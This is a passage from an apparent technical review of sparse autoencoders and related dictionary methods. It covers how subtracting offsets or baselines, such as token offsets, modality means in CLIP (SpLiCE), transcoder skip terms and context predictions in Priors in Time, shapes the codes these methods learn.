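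In the example, ReLU(x₁ − 4x₂) gives the right codes without subtracting the offsets, because the second coordinate identifies the token. This fails if we add a third token, "Lyon", with the offset (3, 1). In a text about France, its activation is (4, 1), which is also the activation of "Paris" in other texts. The code should be 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Paris", but an encoder that receives only the activation must give both the same code. An encoder that subtracts the token's offset gets both right. However, the rest of the language model receives the same vector at that position in both cases, so the two codes would describe a difference that the vector doesn't contain.

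The developers answered that the encoder might predict features better with the full activation, but that subtraction was worth trying. They had earlier trained autoencoders with the token directions removed from the encoder's input. In an ordinary autoencoder, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on each of the words "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context. Without the token directions, such latents tended not to fire directly on those words, which made them harder to interpret. This is only indirect evidence about subtraction, because removing a direction deletes all variation along it, whereas subtracting a fixed vector keeps that variation and shifts its zero point. The 2025 paper kept the original encoder.

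### Separate means for images and text

CLIP models turn images and text into vectors of length one in a shared space, where a picture lies near its caption. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes each image vector as a nonnegative combination of word vectors. The dictionary consists of CLIP's own vectors for 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases, so it doesn't have to be learned.

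The raw vectors don't allow this, because images and text occupy two separate cones. The average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two images or between two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. Nonnegative combinations of vectors in the text cone stay in that cone, so they can't reach the images. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the image mean μ_img from each image vector and the vocabulary mean μ_con from each word vector, and rescale the results to length one. With z as the centered image and C as the centered dictionary, they choose the nonnegative code w that minimizes

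‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁,

and then add μ_img to Cw and rescale again. The codes typically have 5 to 20 nonzero entries. The image mean comes from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

When they left the step out, all three of their measures got worse: classification accuracy, similarity to the original vector, and agreement with human captions. The test compares separate means with no centering, not with a single shared mean, but subtracting the same vector from both groups would leave the distance between them unchanged.

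Bhalla and colleagues also encoded the image mean to see what the subtraction removes. The uncentered dictionary returned "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", and the centered one gave similar words. They conclude that centering removes information about the kind of input, not its content. That is plausible for varied photographs. *MedSAE* (2025) describes an autoencoder for MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. This autoencoder also subtracts a mean for each kind of input, estimated from its own training data, so anything that most of the medical images have in common would become part of the zero point.

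A nonnegative code measured from the mean can represent an image with less of a concept than average only if the dictionary also contains the opposite direction. Antonyms don't provide this direction, since Bhalla and colleagues found that concepts and their antonyms had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 after centering, whereas opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used the same mean subtraction with trained autoencoders, which also have a learned bias that starts at the geometric median. They trained the autoencoders on images and then applied them to text. For images, the learned bias could have absorbed the mean without the subtraction. The subtraction still matters for text because it determines which text vector maps to the origin learned from images.

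Subtracting each group's mean moves the two groups together but can't rotate their directions. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on images and captions and compared the latents for 65 kinds of object. The average cosine distance between each object's image and text directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. They also show that any gap between the image and text means implies different directions, but their theoretical model has no offsets. With a separate offset for each group, the offsets alone could produce the gap, so the measured angles are stronger evidence. If those angles are right, one dictionary with two offsets is still too restrictive. When they kept the two autoencoders separate and matched their latents after training, the correct caption ranked first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for a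 shared autoencoder.

### Baselines computed from the input or its context

A model can also compute the offset instead of looking it up. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear function of the input to a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input:

W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the mean output, so at first the transcoder outputs the mean for every input. After training, its output for a zero code is the linear part's prediction. Adding the linear term improved the approximation without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. An autoencoder would have to restrict this term, because otherwise W_skip could become the identity matrix and copy the input without using the code.

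Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, compute the offset from earlier tokens. Their motivation is that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. An attention step combines the codes of the earlier tokens into a predictable code p. The offset is Dp, where D is the dictionary, and the method subtracts it before encoding the remainder:

n = TopK(Dᵀ(x − Dp))

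x̂ = Dp + Dn.

Only the novel code n has to be sparse. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the reconstruction error was similar to that of ordinary top-k autoencoders, for example 0.139 compared with 0.144 on web text.

This split is almost the opposite of the token table's, which puts the token in the offset and leaves the context to the code. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured how similar each code's structure was to each part, with 1 as the maximum. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow part and 0.18 on the fast part, and the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. In stories, the predictable code grouped tokens by event. A researcher who read only the sparse code would miss much of that structure.

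The predictable part supplied 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, compared with 64–66% for the novel part. A nearly constant vector would also be long and explain little variance, so an ordinary decoder bias might supply some of the predictable part. The predictable part also depends on the current activation, which determines how much weight each earlier token receives, so it is not purely a prediction from the past. A zero in the novel code therefore means that a mixture of earlier tokens, chosen with the current one already known, was enough.
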